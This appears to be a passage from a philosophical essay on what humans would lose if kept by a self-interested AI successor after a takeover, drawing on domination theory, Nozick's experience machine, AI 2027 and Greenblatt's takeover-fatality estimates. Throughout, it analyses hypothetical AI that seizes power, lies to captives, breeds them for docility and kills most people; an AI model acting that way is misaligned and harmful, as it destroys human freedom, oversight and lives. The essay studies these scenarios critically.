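Luck replies to Sparrow that people should not want to be free of every superior power. Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, who would be even harder to overthrow, yet many people, including some nonbelievers, would like God to exist. Luck then describes two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people develop technology that makes them decadent and fearful, and they plan to attack any alien civilisation that might rival them. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other thinking life. In the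 second, the AI stops them. Luck argues that the second future is better, although the AI dominates people in it.

Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to. Parents are a familiar example of such a power. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing their power over their children altogether would sacrifice good care and intimacy.

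The story about the aliens shows that somebody should be able to prevent genocide, but not that the same agent should be able to do anything it likes to people. A power limited to preventing atrocities would have saved the aliens just as well. Parents are also an awkward model, because children grow up and courts can remove them from bad homes. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are and does not argue that people are too immature to govern themselves.

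In any case, the reply works only if the AI interferes for the right reasons, and a successor that kept people because they were useful would interfere for its own. It might stop the attack if it hoped to trade with the aliens, and otherwise it might join in.

Sparrow had to persuade readers that even a kind ruler dominates its subjects. His case is easier to argue when the ruler is a self-interested successor, because it isn't kind. It might provide good doctors, but it would do so to keep people useful.

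People who objected to a self-interested successor's decision would have to show that it had misunderstood its own interests, whereas they could try to show a friendly AI that it had misunderstood theirs. If the successor planned to close a theatre, for example, they might argue that losing it would make them worse at their jobs. Parents might push their children towards whatever skills the successor currently wanted.

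But being needed could give people a little power of their own. Freedom from domination, which philosophers call *republican* freedom, requires what Pettit calls "antipower", meaning power over whoever governs you. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies his theory to AI, quotes his image of a doorkeeper. To be free, you need the doors to be open and nobody to be able to close, jam or hide one more or less with impunity.

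A successor that needed honest verdicts from human judges couldn't bully them without undermining those verdicts, so it would dominate them slightly less than a friendly AI that needed nothing from anyone. The judges would lose this protection once the successor no longer needed their honest verdicts.

### The giant in the hills

Some philosophers deny that power takes away much freedom if its holder will almost certainly never use it. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, retells an example by Matthew Kramer. A giant born in a village is strong and clever enough to make everyone obey her, but she loathes the idea and goes to live in distant hills where she won't meet anybody. Kramer finds it hard to believe that her existence makes the villagers unfree.

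Kramer and Ian Carter, who defends a similar view, do not conclude that the slaves of kind masters are free. They measure freedom by the combinations of actions a person could perform, weighted by the probability that nobody will interfere. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either, but not both. A slave may likewise be free to speak her mind and free to avoid a beating, but not to do both. Even a small chance that her master will change his mind and interfere also reduces her freedom now. As Goldwater explains, Pettit thinks slavery by its nature makes people unfree, while Carter and Kramer think whether it does depends on the facts.

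For a kept population, even small risks would mount up. If the chance that the successor takes away a particular freedom is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance that people still have it after t years is

*(1 − r)^t*

If r were one in 1,000 a year, someone who lived for 80 years would have a 92% chance of never losing that freedom, but the population's chance of keeping it for 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. If r were one in a million, the population's chance would be 99%, so a successor as reliable as the giant would leave people with nearly all the freedom they had.

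A self-interested successor would probably be less reliable than the giant, which hates interfering. The successor would leave people alone only while it had no reason to interfere, and its needs, rivals and technology could all change in 10,000 years. The probability of interference is also irrelevant to the ceiling on technology, because the successor would enforce that ceiling against anyone who tried to exceed it.

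Defenders of non-domination also answer that unused power can still affect people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a kind husband in a society that lets husbands control their wives. He may never use that power, but it can still influence whether anyone offers his wife a job.

This answer needs some limit, because a stranger could always stab you in the street, and that possibility alone doesn't make you unfree to go for a walk. Pettit and Quentin Skinner therefore ask whether anyone could stab you with impunity. Critics point out that some stabbings happen even where the police catch every attacker. They also object that almost any large group could overpower you if its members worked together, so by this test everyone would be unfree. Even if these objections work among humans, they do little to show that people would be free under a successor, which could act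 with impunity and wouldn't need accomplices.

Ingham and Lovett proposed another test in 2019. Roughly, a possible interference can be ignored if nobody would act differently after learning for certain that it would never happen. On a capped Earth, investors would rush to build chip factories if they learned that the successor would never interfere again, so its power can't be ignored under this test.

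Jafarov and Huseynli reply that the test can also excuse domination. They imagine a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house, and a wife who is terminally ill and too depressed to want to go out. Everyone knows this, so nobody's behaviour depends on whether he would stop her, yet he still has the power to do it. A population that had lost all interest in leaving its reserve could be in the same position.

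Boccacci thinks domination can reduce the value of people's freedom without reducing the amount. A kind master's slave might have more options than she would if she were free but destitute, but she lacks the standing of a free citizen, may find it hard to respect herself, and finds it harder to plan.

In his example, a slave can have lunch and coffee in either order. Lunch is worth 5 to her now or 10 later, and coffee is worth 7 now or 15 later. She should have lunch first, which gives her a total of 20 instead of 17. But suppose there is only a chance p that her master will leave her free later. Lunch first is then worth 5 + 15p on average, and coffee first is worth 7 + 10p, so she should have coffee first if p is below 40%. If she can't tell what p is, she may choose badly.

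A self-interested successor might disrupt people's lives less than a moody human master would, because people who understood its needs could predict when it would interfere and plan around it. This predictability would do less for their self-respect, since they would still know that they were free only with its permission.

### Would a good future be any different?

In a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov assumes that any future humanity has will be under superintelligent governance, even if people fully succeed in giving AI the right values. This raises a different problem for Sparrow, because if both are right, an AI would dominate people in the best future as well as in captivity, so domination couldn't be what makes captivity worse.

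Sparrow concludes that this is a strong reason not to build superintelligence at all. People could then go on living under laws they can change. Nesov favours a long delay, perhaps 1,000 years or more, but his good future still eventually includes a superintelligence.

He denies that this has to mean coercion. People obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce them, and a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. But the laws of physics don't change, whereas a superintelligence that had merely chosen not to coerce people could change its mind. If it followed public rules that it was unable to alter, people would live within limits without being at anyone's mercy.

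One way to bind a superintelligence would be to make it incapable of wanting certain things. Sparrow worries that it would then no longer be an agent, but Luck does not. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

Another way would be to let the AI act only in ways that people recognise. Conitzer illustrates a possible drawback in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, where he imagines humans who serve ants but may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus arrives, the humans can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

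People might also try to share control. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests a superintelligence with a limited role in government against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to correct it or shut it down, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. It fails four of them for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience. Non-domination is harder to secure, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they can't tell whether it is arbitrary, and the gap in ability would be permanent.

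Rost also finds that the usual checks on power would start to fail together. A court can normally catch what a parliament has missed, but if both had to ask the AI what it was doing, they would probably miss the same things.

An off switch might work despite the gap in intelligence, since people don't need to be very intelligent to use one. Rost says that overriding the AI must not require abilities that the people in charge lack. They would still have to know when to use the switch and be able to manage without the AI afterwards.

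Nobody has shown that such limits would hold. But people who still had control could try to set them before handing over any power, and could refuse to hand it over if the attempt failed. A kept population could not protect itself this way, because a successor with decisive power could undo any limit it had accepted. If a superintelligence cannot be bound, captivity and Nesov's good future would both involve domination, and would differ mainly in whether the AI cared how people's lives went.

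### Running everything except the future

People can have much personal freedom but very little self-government. In the early 1980s people in Hong Kong, then a British colony, could mostly trade, travel, worship and publish as they liked. But the British government appointed their governor, and they could not vote directly for any member of the legislature until 1991. When Britain and China agreed on the territory's future in 1984, Hong Kong was not a party to the agreement.

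A kept population might be in that position permanently. Even if it made most of its own laws, it might have no say over how many people there were, where they could live or what they could become.

In the enclosure, the successor would decide all of these things. People in the reserve could run their own courts, schools and farms with more independence than many small countries have, but they couldn't expand their territory, and its size would eventually limit their population. The capped Earth would still have its parliaments and the United Nations, which could decide nearly everything except whether to build minds as powerful as the successor's. That single restriction would prevent people from ever becoming strong enough to overrule or remove the successor.

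Rost describes two reasons for leaving decisions to the people they affect. The first is that those people may be able to decide effectively, and the second is that governing yourself is valuable even if somebody else would do it better. A successor that was better than people at everything would weaken the first reason in every area of policy. A self-interested successor would not care about the second, though it might still let people govern themselves if it wanted to see how they did it.

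Even if the AIs were more capable than people, that would not give them a right to rule people. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Your doctor may know better than you what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control your diet.

Even a devoted keeper might leave people no say in their future. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, humans spread through the galaxy only to keep ants safe. The ants stay on Earth because the humans regard the anthill as sacred and won't change it. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, but they don't know what a planet is. In the next scenario, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood such things, and its members disagree. A self-interested successor would have no reason to set up such a council.

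But self-government doesn't guarantee personal freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a permanent minority, whose members take part in every vote and always lose. The majority can oppress them even though the society governs itself. This would be especially dangerous in a sealed reserve, because nobody could leave. A woman whose neighbours voted to ban her religion would have to stay among them, whereas on the capped Earth she could move to another country. She might reasonably prefer the capped Earth, even if the reserve governed itself more fully.

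## If the people were content, would anything be missing?

A kept population might lack most of these freedoms and not mind. Suppose a gardener in the domed town is healthy, likes her neighbours, enjoys her work and has never asked to leave. Whether anything is missing from her life may depend on why she is content, and there are three main possibilities.

- She knows the facts. The successor keeps the town as a backup crew and won't let her go, and she has made her peace with that.
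- The successor has deceived her. She believes that a war poisoned the air outside and that the dome shelters the last survivors.
- The successor has altered her. It bred her ancestors to be calm, or it puts something in the water.

### Making peace with the dome

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question whether getting what you want is a good measure of how well society treats you. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, yet by that measure he loses nothing if somebody keeps him away from them. Philosophers call wants that shrink in this way *adaptive preferences*.

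The gardener may have done the same. If she longed to see the sea at 20 but had decided by 40 that it was overrated, her satisfaction at 40 is poor evidence that she has lost nothing by living in the dome.

Some adaptation is sensible, though. A climber whose knees give out may take up chess and come to love it. He knows what he is doing and why, and he doesn't have to pretend that mountains are dull. Elster calls this deliberate change character planning, whereas the fox's wants changed without his noticing the cause. Elster begins his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change and the courage to change what one can. But when the gardener cannot change something, it is mostly because the successor has decided not to let her.

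In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that some of people's preferences are a bad basis for social policy. In one of her examples from India, a woman called Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years before she left, and only later held firm views about her right to bodily integrity. In another, a group of village women put up with poor conditions until they took part in a consciousness-raising programme. Afterwards they were much less content, and they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If satisfaction were the only measure, the programme would have made them worse off.

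Nussbaum would judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do, and leave them to choose whether to do it. A woman who stays in a town she could leave has a capability that a woman behind a locked door lacks, even if they spend every day the same way. The gardener lacks this capability too, so her society fails the test however happy she is.

One critic replies that women like those in the villages never preferred dirty water, but made the best of it and would have chosen clean water as soon as they knew they could get it. The critic adds that people who really have acquired a taste for poor conditions are usually still better off getting what they now want. That seems right about the gardener, because taking the garden away at 60 would hurt her even if she took up gardening as a consolation.

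Her contentment therefore counts as welfare on most views, and hedonists would count all of it. Some desire theorists would discount it, because they count only the wants that a person would keep if she were well informed and had thought them over freely. She is well informed, but they could still doubt that she was free to reach a different conclusion. The successor could settle much of that doubt by opening the door for a few years and seeing who left. Until it does, we know from her contentment that she can live well without the sea, but we don't know whether she would have chosen to.

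### The poisoned air

A successor that kept people to observe them would have the strongest reason to lie to them. Philosophers who ask what people might lose by believing a pleasant lie usually start with a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loved you back. Once inside, you would not remember plugging in. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that their refusal would show they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

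Many philosophers have treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested whether it deserves that status. He surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven versions of the story. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

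Some of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said people depended on them, although Nozick had specified that everyone could plug in.

Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. He told 24 of them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and only 3 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this 13% as his result, but it is weak evidence about the value of reality, because almost anyone would rather not be in jail. In a more informative version, he said nothing about life outside, and 54% chose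 to leave. In another, he told students that they were really rich artists living in Monaco, and half still stayed in the machine.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever you already have. If he is right, people refuse Nozick's machine partly because it would replace the life they know. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. He concluded that this fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may refuse because they dislike risk, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there.

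Basil Smith has a different explanation, which *Experience machine experiments* sets out to test. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you knew, and it is reasonable to want to keep your friends. Smith also complained that De Brigard's groups were too small and his procedure unclear. But Smith's own survey, which covered a wider range of people in two countries, gave a similar result, with 71% saying they would stay connected, compared with 59% in the most similar of De Brigard's scenarios.

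Both explanations would apply to a kept population. If the successor told the gardener the truth and offered to let her go, she might stay because the dome was familiar, or because her husband and friends lived there. Her choice wouldn't show that the lie was harmless. Readers who find her life repellent have equal reason to doubt their own reaction, because they are used to life outside.

Her life also differs from life in the machine, because her friends are real people and her neighbours eat the vegetables she grows. But she is wrong about why the dome exists and who controls it. Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman is closer to her case. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they have all been using him. Most people think he had a worse life than a man who felt the same and was right. In a survey of this kind by Rowland, more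 than 90% said that a stranger should choose the real life over an equally pleasant false one, though the survey didn't let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good.

Hedonists would say that the lie doesn't harm the gardener if she never finds out and it never leads her to do anything that makes her less happy. Desire theorists would say that it harms her if she wants to know the truth about her world, as most people do, but not if she cares only about her experiences. Objective-list theorists who include knowledge would say that her ignorance makes her life worse, whatever she wants. The surveys don't show which theory is right, but they make it harder to dismiss the hedonists by claiming that everyone's intuitions go against them.

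### An audience that always approves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, with two endings. In the darker one, AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 and then fill the Earth with laboratories and data centres. They also make "bioengineered human-like creatures" that sit in something like offices all day, watching readouts of the AIs' progress and excitedly approving of everything.

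The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, the AI whose goals shaped this world. Its makers trained it to succeed at difficult tasks and look good doing it, and it ended up with almost no concern for what people wanted. It presumably still likes approval, and the creatures provide it more reliably than people did.

The objections to the gardener's contentment barely apply to these creatures. They may not be deceived, since the readouts may be accurate. Their wants haven't shrunk, because they never wanted anything else. If they feel as delighted as they look, hedonists and desire theorists who count every want equally would have to say that their lives go very well. An objective-list theorist could still say that they lack achievement, friendship and any real understanding of what they are applauding.

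A successor could produce something similar by breeding, without the laboratory. Breeders predict how far a trait will shift in one generation with the equation

*R = h²S*

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, R is how far their children do, and h² is heritability, here the share of the variation between people that they reliably pass on. Suppose h² for contentment is 0.3, and only the more contented half of each generation has children. S is then about 0.8 standard deviations, so R is 0.24. If h² and the amount of variation stayed the same, 20 generations would shift the average by 4.8 standard deviations. An ordinary child would then be more content than the happiest of 10,000 founders had probably been. That would take about 600 years, and genetic engineering could be much faster.

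Keeping the creatures alive probably would not preserve humanity. *AI 2027* compares them to corgis, which descend from wolves. Hundreds of millions of dogs are alive today, but breeding happy corgis would not fulfill a promise to save the wolf. *AI 2027* evidently doesn't count the creatures as surviving humans either, since it describes stored genomes and brain scans as the "sole surviving artifacts" of the earlier era. A footnote allows only that, because of the scans, arguably few people really died.

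Change alone can't be the problem, since humans have changed a great deal since the Stone Age and would go on changing in a good future. Who makes the changes can't be the whole problem either. Another footnote suggests that it is, by calling the AIs Conditioners, C. S. Lewis's word for those who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". But if a virus had made everyone approve of everything, something just as important would have been lost. The best reason for denying that the creatures are humanity in any sense worth preserving is that they can't disapprove. They can't argue about how to live, regret a decision or want their children to do better. A calmer gardener who could still do all that would remain recognisably human, though there is no sharp line between her and the creatures.

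It is also hard to say whom breeding harms. If the successor drugs a woman who values her bad temper, she loses something she cared about. A child bred to be calm never had another temperament to lose, and without the breeding programme a different child would have been born instead. So if the calm child's life is good, she can't complain that the programme made her worse off. The people the successor stopped from having children because they were not calm enough have the clearest complaint.

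### The polite gangster

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat rational beings merely as a means, but always as ends in themselves. A successor that kept people only because they were useful would seem to break this rule, even if it fed them well.

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) argues that bad motives don't by themselves make an act wrong. He imagines a gangster who regards other people as tools and would injure them whenever it benefited him. The gangster pays for a cup of coffee only because robbing the seller isn't worth the trouble. He treats the seller merely as a means, and his attitude is wrong, but paying for the coffee is not. Parfit (2017) also gives the example of an egoist who saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. The rescue has no moral worth, but it would be absurd to call it wrong.

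By the same reasoning, a successor does nothing wrong when it cures the gardener's pneumonia to keep her working. It does wrong when it locks people in, lies to them or controls births, and those acts would still need a justification if it did them out of love. By Parfit's test, harming people without their consent is wrong unless it is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great for that aim. Keeping people as a backup workforce for a machine civilisation that took over the world is unlikely to pass that test.

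A successor might try to excuse the lie. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people can't agree to be deceived, because agreeing requires knowing what is happening and having some power over it. Parfit replies with a case in which you ask him whether Grey is a murderer. If you knew the truth, you couldn't hide it, and Grey would kill you. Parfit thinks he should lie, because you would agree to be deceived if you could then forget agreeing. The successor could likewise claim that the town is useful only while its people are ignorant, and that they would rather be ignorant than dead. But Parfit would be protecting you from somebody else, whereas the successor would itself be the one threatening to kill the people it lied to.

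The keeper's motive doesn't decide whether feeding people is wrong, but it may decide what kind of relationship they have with the keeper. Parfit compares two scientists. One will cause her laboratory animals any amount of pain to get better data. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they work less well. Even if the first scientist happens to run a painless experiment, she still treats her animals merely as a means, because she would hurt them if that were even slightly more convenient.

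Even a little restraint can be enough to avoid treating someone merely as a means. Bandits once held up a boat on which Parfit's mother was travelling in China. Their principles let them take only half of anyone's property, so they asked her to choose between her engagement ring and her wedding ring. They robbed her, but in Parfit's view they did not treat her merely as a means. The same would be true of a successor that kept one promise to people when it would have gained more by breaking it. A successor that cared about people only for their usefulness would never keep a promise in that situation.

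Philip Pettit, whose account of domination rests on what a master could do, makes a similar point about affection in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He argues that some goods require others to treat you well now and to be ready to do so if circumstances changed. A friend would help you even if helping became inconvenient. Someone who would drop you once you stopped being useful isn't your friend now, even if you stay useful all your life and never find out. Respect and love work the same way. The gardener could get medicine and good company from the successor's arrangements, but not the successor's friendship.

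Pettit's requirement needs limits, because even a devoted friend might abandon you to save his own child. It is also unclear how much people need a ruler's love. Few people mind that their water company doesn't love them, as long as the water is clean and someone can hold the company accountable.

The more serious loss would be in people's relationships with one another. If the gardener's husband would love her whatever the successor wanted, she has that good in full. But suppose the successor keeps couples together by drugging them and would change the dose if it wanted them to separate. By Pettit's standard, it is then doubtful that her husband loves her either, even if he treats her tenderly.

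### Losses that a hedonist would count

The table shows which of these losses depend on a disputed theory.

| What may be missing | Who would count it as a loss | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs about her world | Most objective-list theorists; desire theorists, if she wants the truth | Hedonists |
| Wants that she formed freely | Nussbaum; desire theorists who count only informed and free wants | Hedonists; desire theorists who count every want |
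| The ability to disapprove | Most objective-list theorists | Hedonists; desire theorists, if she doesn't want it |
| Care that would outlast her usefulness | Pettit; people who want to matter to their keeper | Hedonists, if the care never stops |

The last entry matters most in practice, because a hedonist can ignore motives only if the good treatment continues. In the pure case, the good treatment would stop once people were no longer useful. So anyone who wants the gardener's grandchildren to be happy has a reason to care why the successor looks after her, whatever they think about friendship or respect.

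Whichever of the three theories is right, she might not be content. People who could lose their homes for complaining might say they were happy when they were not. If the successor chose parents by what they said or how calm they looked, it could breed people who hid their distress well. Zookeepers already face a similar problem, since an animal lying still at the back of its cage may be calm or distressed. The successor might be able to read feelings directly from the brain, but if it needed only quiet workers, it would have no reason to check.

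## How much of a good human future would be missing?

The gardener's town holds 10,000 people. About eight billion people are alive today, so if the successor filled the town by lottery, each would have a one in 800,000 chance of a place. However happy the town was, it would leave out nearly everyone now living and everyone who might have been born later if humanity had kept control and grown.

### The billions it would not need

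A successor that wanted only 10,000 people could get there without killing the others, by stopping them from having children and waiting about a century. But it would have to keep the Earth habitable in the meantime, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses how many people now alive would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that badly defy their developers' intentions, seized power. On average he expects about half to die, or four billion people, but the possible outcomes range from almost everyone surviving to human extinction, which he gives a chance of around 25%.

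Most of the danger in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industry. AIs building as fast as they could might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, and people would die as a side effect. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to prevent this, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That leaves people safe from industry in roughly 70% of cases. After allowing for AIs that care a great deal about people, or that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

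The AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it would amount to killing them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, killing people might help AIs take or keep power. If industry doesn't wipe humanity out, he expects this to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%. If humanity survives, he thinks about 35% of people die anyway, so the expected share of deaths is

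*0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51*

Greenblatt uses "death" broadly, counting people whose brains an AI rewires so that they highly approve of it, and people whom AIs upload if those people would object even after thinking it over.

He isn't very confident in these numbers, and he thinks people should act much the same whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90%. When the forum's editors promoted his post, he said it was a pity they had no better one to choose. Later, in the comments, he was slightly more pessimistic and gave about a 35% chance that industry kills more than half of humanity or does something as bad to them.

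Even the more pessimistic number is probably too low for a successor that keeps people only because they are useful. Greenblatt accepts that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. He hopes they would have a motive, and when a commenter asked where it would come from, he guessed 60% from trade with other agents and 40% from the AIs caring a little. A purely self-interested successor wouldn't care, so only trade could protect the people it had no use for. Trade might save all eight billion people if another agent wanted everyone kept alive, but not if it wanted only a sample.

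Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover is based partly on human coups, which usually kill few people. Several commenters object that coup leaders want a population to rule. He answers that rulers whose income comes from minerals need few citizens and still tend to avoid mass killing, and one critic replies that such rulers have to worry about sanctions. A successor that wanted only 10,000 people and had nobody to fear would have neither of these reasons to avoid mass killing. But Greenblatt points out that AIs might need human allies for a time, and that killing people early could provoke a stronger response while the AIs could still lose.

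### A catastrophe with survivors

One commenter on Greenblatt's post distinguishes two disasters. In the first, everybody dies suddenly and early. In the second, over the next 500 years or more, far fewer people are born and thrive than otherwise would have. The gardener's town could avoid the first disaster, if the successor let everyone else grow old, and still be an example of the second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included such cases when he introduced the idea of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Examples are a life sentence in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk threatens all of humanity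 with a terminal harm, which does not have to involve anyone dying.

He divided these disasters into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but people can never develop into "posthumanity", his term for beings with far greater abilities than ours. In a shriek, some kind of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow, irreversible loss of what we value after a posthuman civilisation has arisen.

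For the people in it, the town is what Bostrom calls a crunch, in which humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. One of his examples is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress for good, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, which are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life.

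In 2013 Bostrom replaced these names with plainer ones. Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. Flawed realisation means humanity reaches maturity, but in a hopelessly defective way. The gardener and her neighbours would stagnate while the successor reached maturity, so anyone who regards the successor as humanity's heir might call the same future a flawed realisation.

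Toby Ord, another philosopher, starts from the loss of humanity's potential. In *The precipice* (2020), he describes three futures that people could get locked into: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. He also distinguishes between dystopias that nobody wants, that only some of the inhabitants want, and that most of them want. So even if the successor had bred the whole town to love the dome, the town could still be a dystopia of the kind most people want.

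Whether a town full of healthy people who enjoy their work counts as a catastrophe depends on what it replaces and how the loss is measured. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose the best future open to humanity was worth 100, every other future was worth 1, and the successor's takeover guarantees a future worth 1. Humanity has then lost 99% of its potential. But if it had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the best future, the expected value before the takeover was about 1.1, and the takeover reduced it by only about 9%. Someone who was already pessimistic about humanity's future could therefore see the town as a small loss.

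The loss must also be permanent. Bostrom says that even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be a horror from which humanity as a whole could recover. People kept as a backup in case a successor fails have an unusual chance of recovery. If the successor's chance of failing for good were one in a million each year, it would probably be gone within a million years. The 10,000 people could then grow in number by 1% a year and reach ten billion in about 1,400 years. If humanity had a billion years on Earth, it would have lost about a thousandth of them. But the successor would try to prevent this recovery by making sure its caretakers wanted to switch it back on.

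### Counting the lives

If nobody ever gets out, the loss in numbers follows from

*lives = people alive at once × years ÷ years per life*

The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If the town always held 10,000 people who lived to 80, 125 billion people would live there in that time. *Astronomical waste*, an essay named after a 2003 paper by Bostrom, puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion, so even this tiny town could have more people in its future than humanity has had so far.

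The capped Earth, with ten billion people on the same planet for the same time, would have 125 million billion lives, a million times as many. Both arrangements might count as keeping humanity, despite that difference.

Bostrom's 2003 estimate assumed that people had settled space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. At ten billion people per star, it could support 10^23 people at once. Over a billion years that would come to about 10^30 lives, ten trillion times as many as on the capped Earth. Bostrom's figure for simulated people, who would need much less room, was far higher.

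A billion years is a generous assumption for the town, because people would have to stay useful the whole time. If the successor found a substitute for them after 10,000 years, 1.25 million people would have lived there, roughly the present population of Prague.

### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether these numbers amount to a tragedy. This is a central dispute in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them. The table compares the town with ten billion people on Earth, assuming that every future life is good and worth 10 units of welfare to the person living it.

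| View | What makes an outcome better | What the town lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | More welfare in all | 99.9999% of the value |
| Average | More welfare per person | 36%, or nothing if past lives were just as good |
| Critical-level | More welfare above a set threshold per life | 99.9999%, if the threshold is below 10 |
| Bounded | More good lives, but each adds less, up to a ceiling | 29% or nearly everything, depending on the ceiling |
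| Person-affecting | Benefits to particular people | Whatever people lose who would exist anyway |

The case is simplest for total utilitarians, who think the town could make up for its small size only if its people's lives were a million times better. But their view implies that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, a sufficiently huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, the deaths of the eight billion people now alive are also only about one part in 15 million of the lives missing from the town's future, and many people find it hard to believe that killing everyone would be such a small part of the harm.

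The usual version of the average view, which averages over everyone who ever lives, ranks the town below the larger future even though people in both are equally well off. Suppose the 100 billion people born so far had lives worth 2 each on average, because so many of them were hungry or died young. With the town's 125 billion lives added, the average for all of history is 6.4. With the larger future it is almost exactly 10, because the good lives vastly outnumber the past ones. Parfit thought this kind of dependence on the past was absurd, because whether it would be good to have a child can't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

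People who hold a critical-level view think a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold, say 3. If future lives were worth 10 units each, they would agree with total utilitarians. But if those lives were worth only 2, each would make the world slightly worse, so they would prefer the town because it has fewer lives. They avoid the repugnant conclusion, but must accept that creating somebody who is glad to be alive can be bad.

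On a bounded view, the value of n lives might be

*1 − e^(−n/k)*

where k sets how soon further lives stop adding much. With k at 100 billion, the town achieves 71% of the greatest possible value. With k at a million billion, it achieves about a hundredth of 1%, while the larger future still reaches almost all of it. There is no agreed way to choose k. One reason for setting a ceiling at all is that the ten-billionth life much like the others seems to add less than the tenth. If so, variety matters, and a town that lived the same way for a billion years might score even worse than its head count implies.

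On person-affecting views, almost all of the harm falls on people alive now, because people who never exist lose nothing. If four billion people alive now died, each losing 40 years, the loss would be 160 billion years of life. Survivors could also lose their homes, their work and the children they wanted. Like the child bred to be calm, their descendants would have much less to complain about if their lives were good, because without the takeover other people would have been born instead.

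Someone with this view might even prefer the town. Bostrom observes that many people want to live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. He says that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, even a smooth transition that took 80 years would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. A successor that cured ageing for its caretakers would do more for them than a human civilisation that found the cure a century later, but only one person in every 800,000 would benefit.

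So the loss looks small only if the successor lets the existing billions live out their lives, and either the unborn count for little or nothing or value levels off quickly. A successor that wanted only 10,000 people would have no reason to let the rest live out their lives.

### A sliver of the universe

If the best possible future is the standard, humanity may miss most of it without any help from a successor. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding disasters such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the town would count as a failure to survive. Flourishing is how good the future is if people do survive. In MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) to the series, the expected value of the future is roughly

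*S × F*

where S is the chance of surviving and F is the value of the future that follows, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve.

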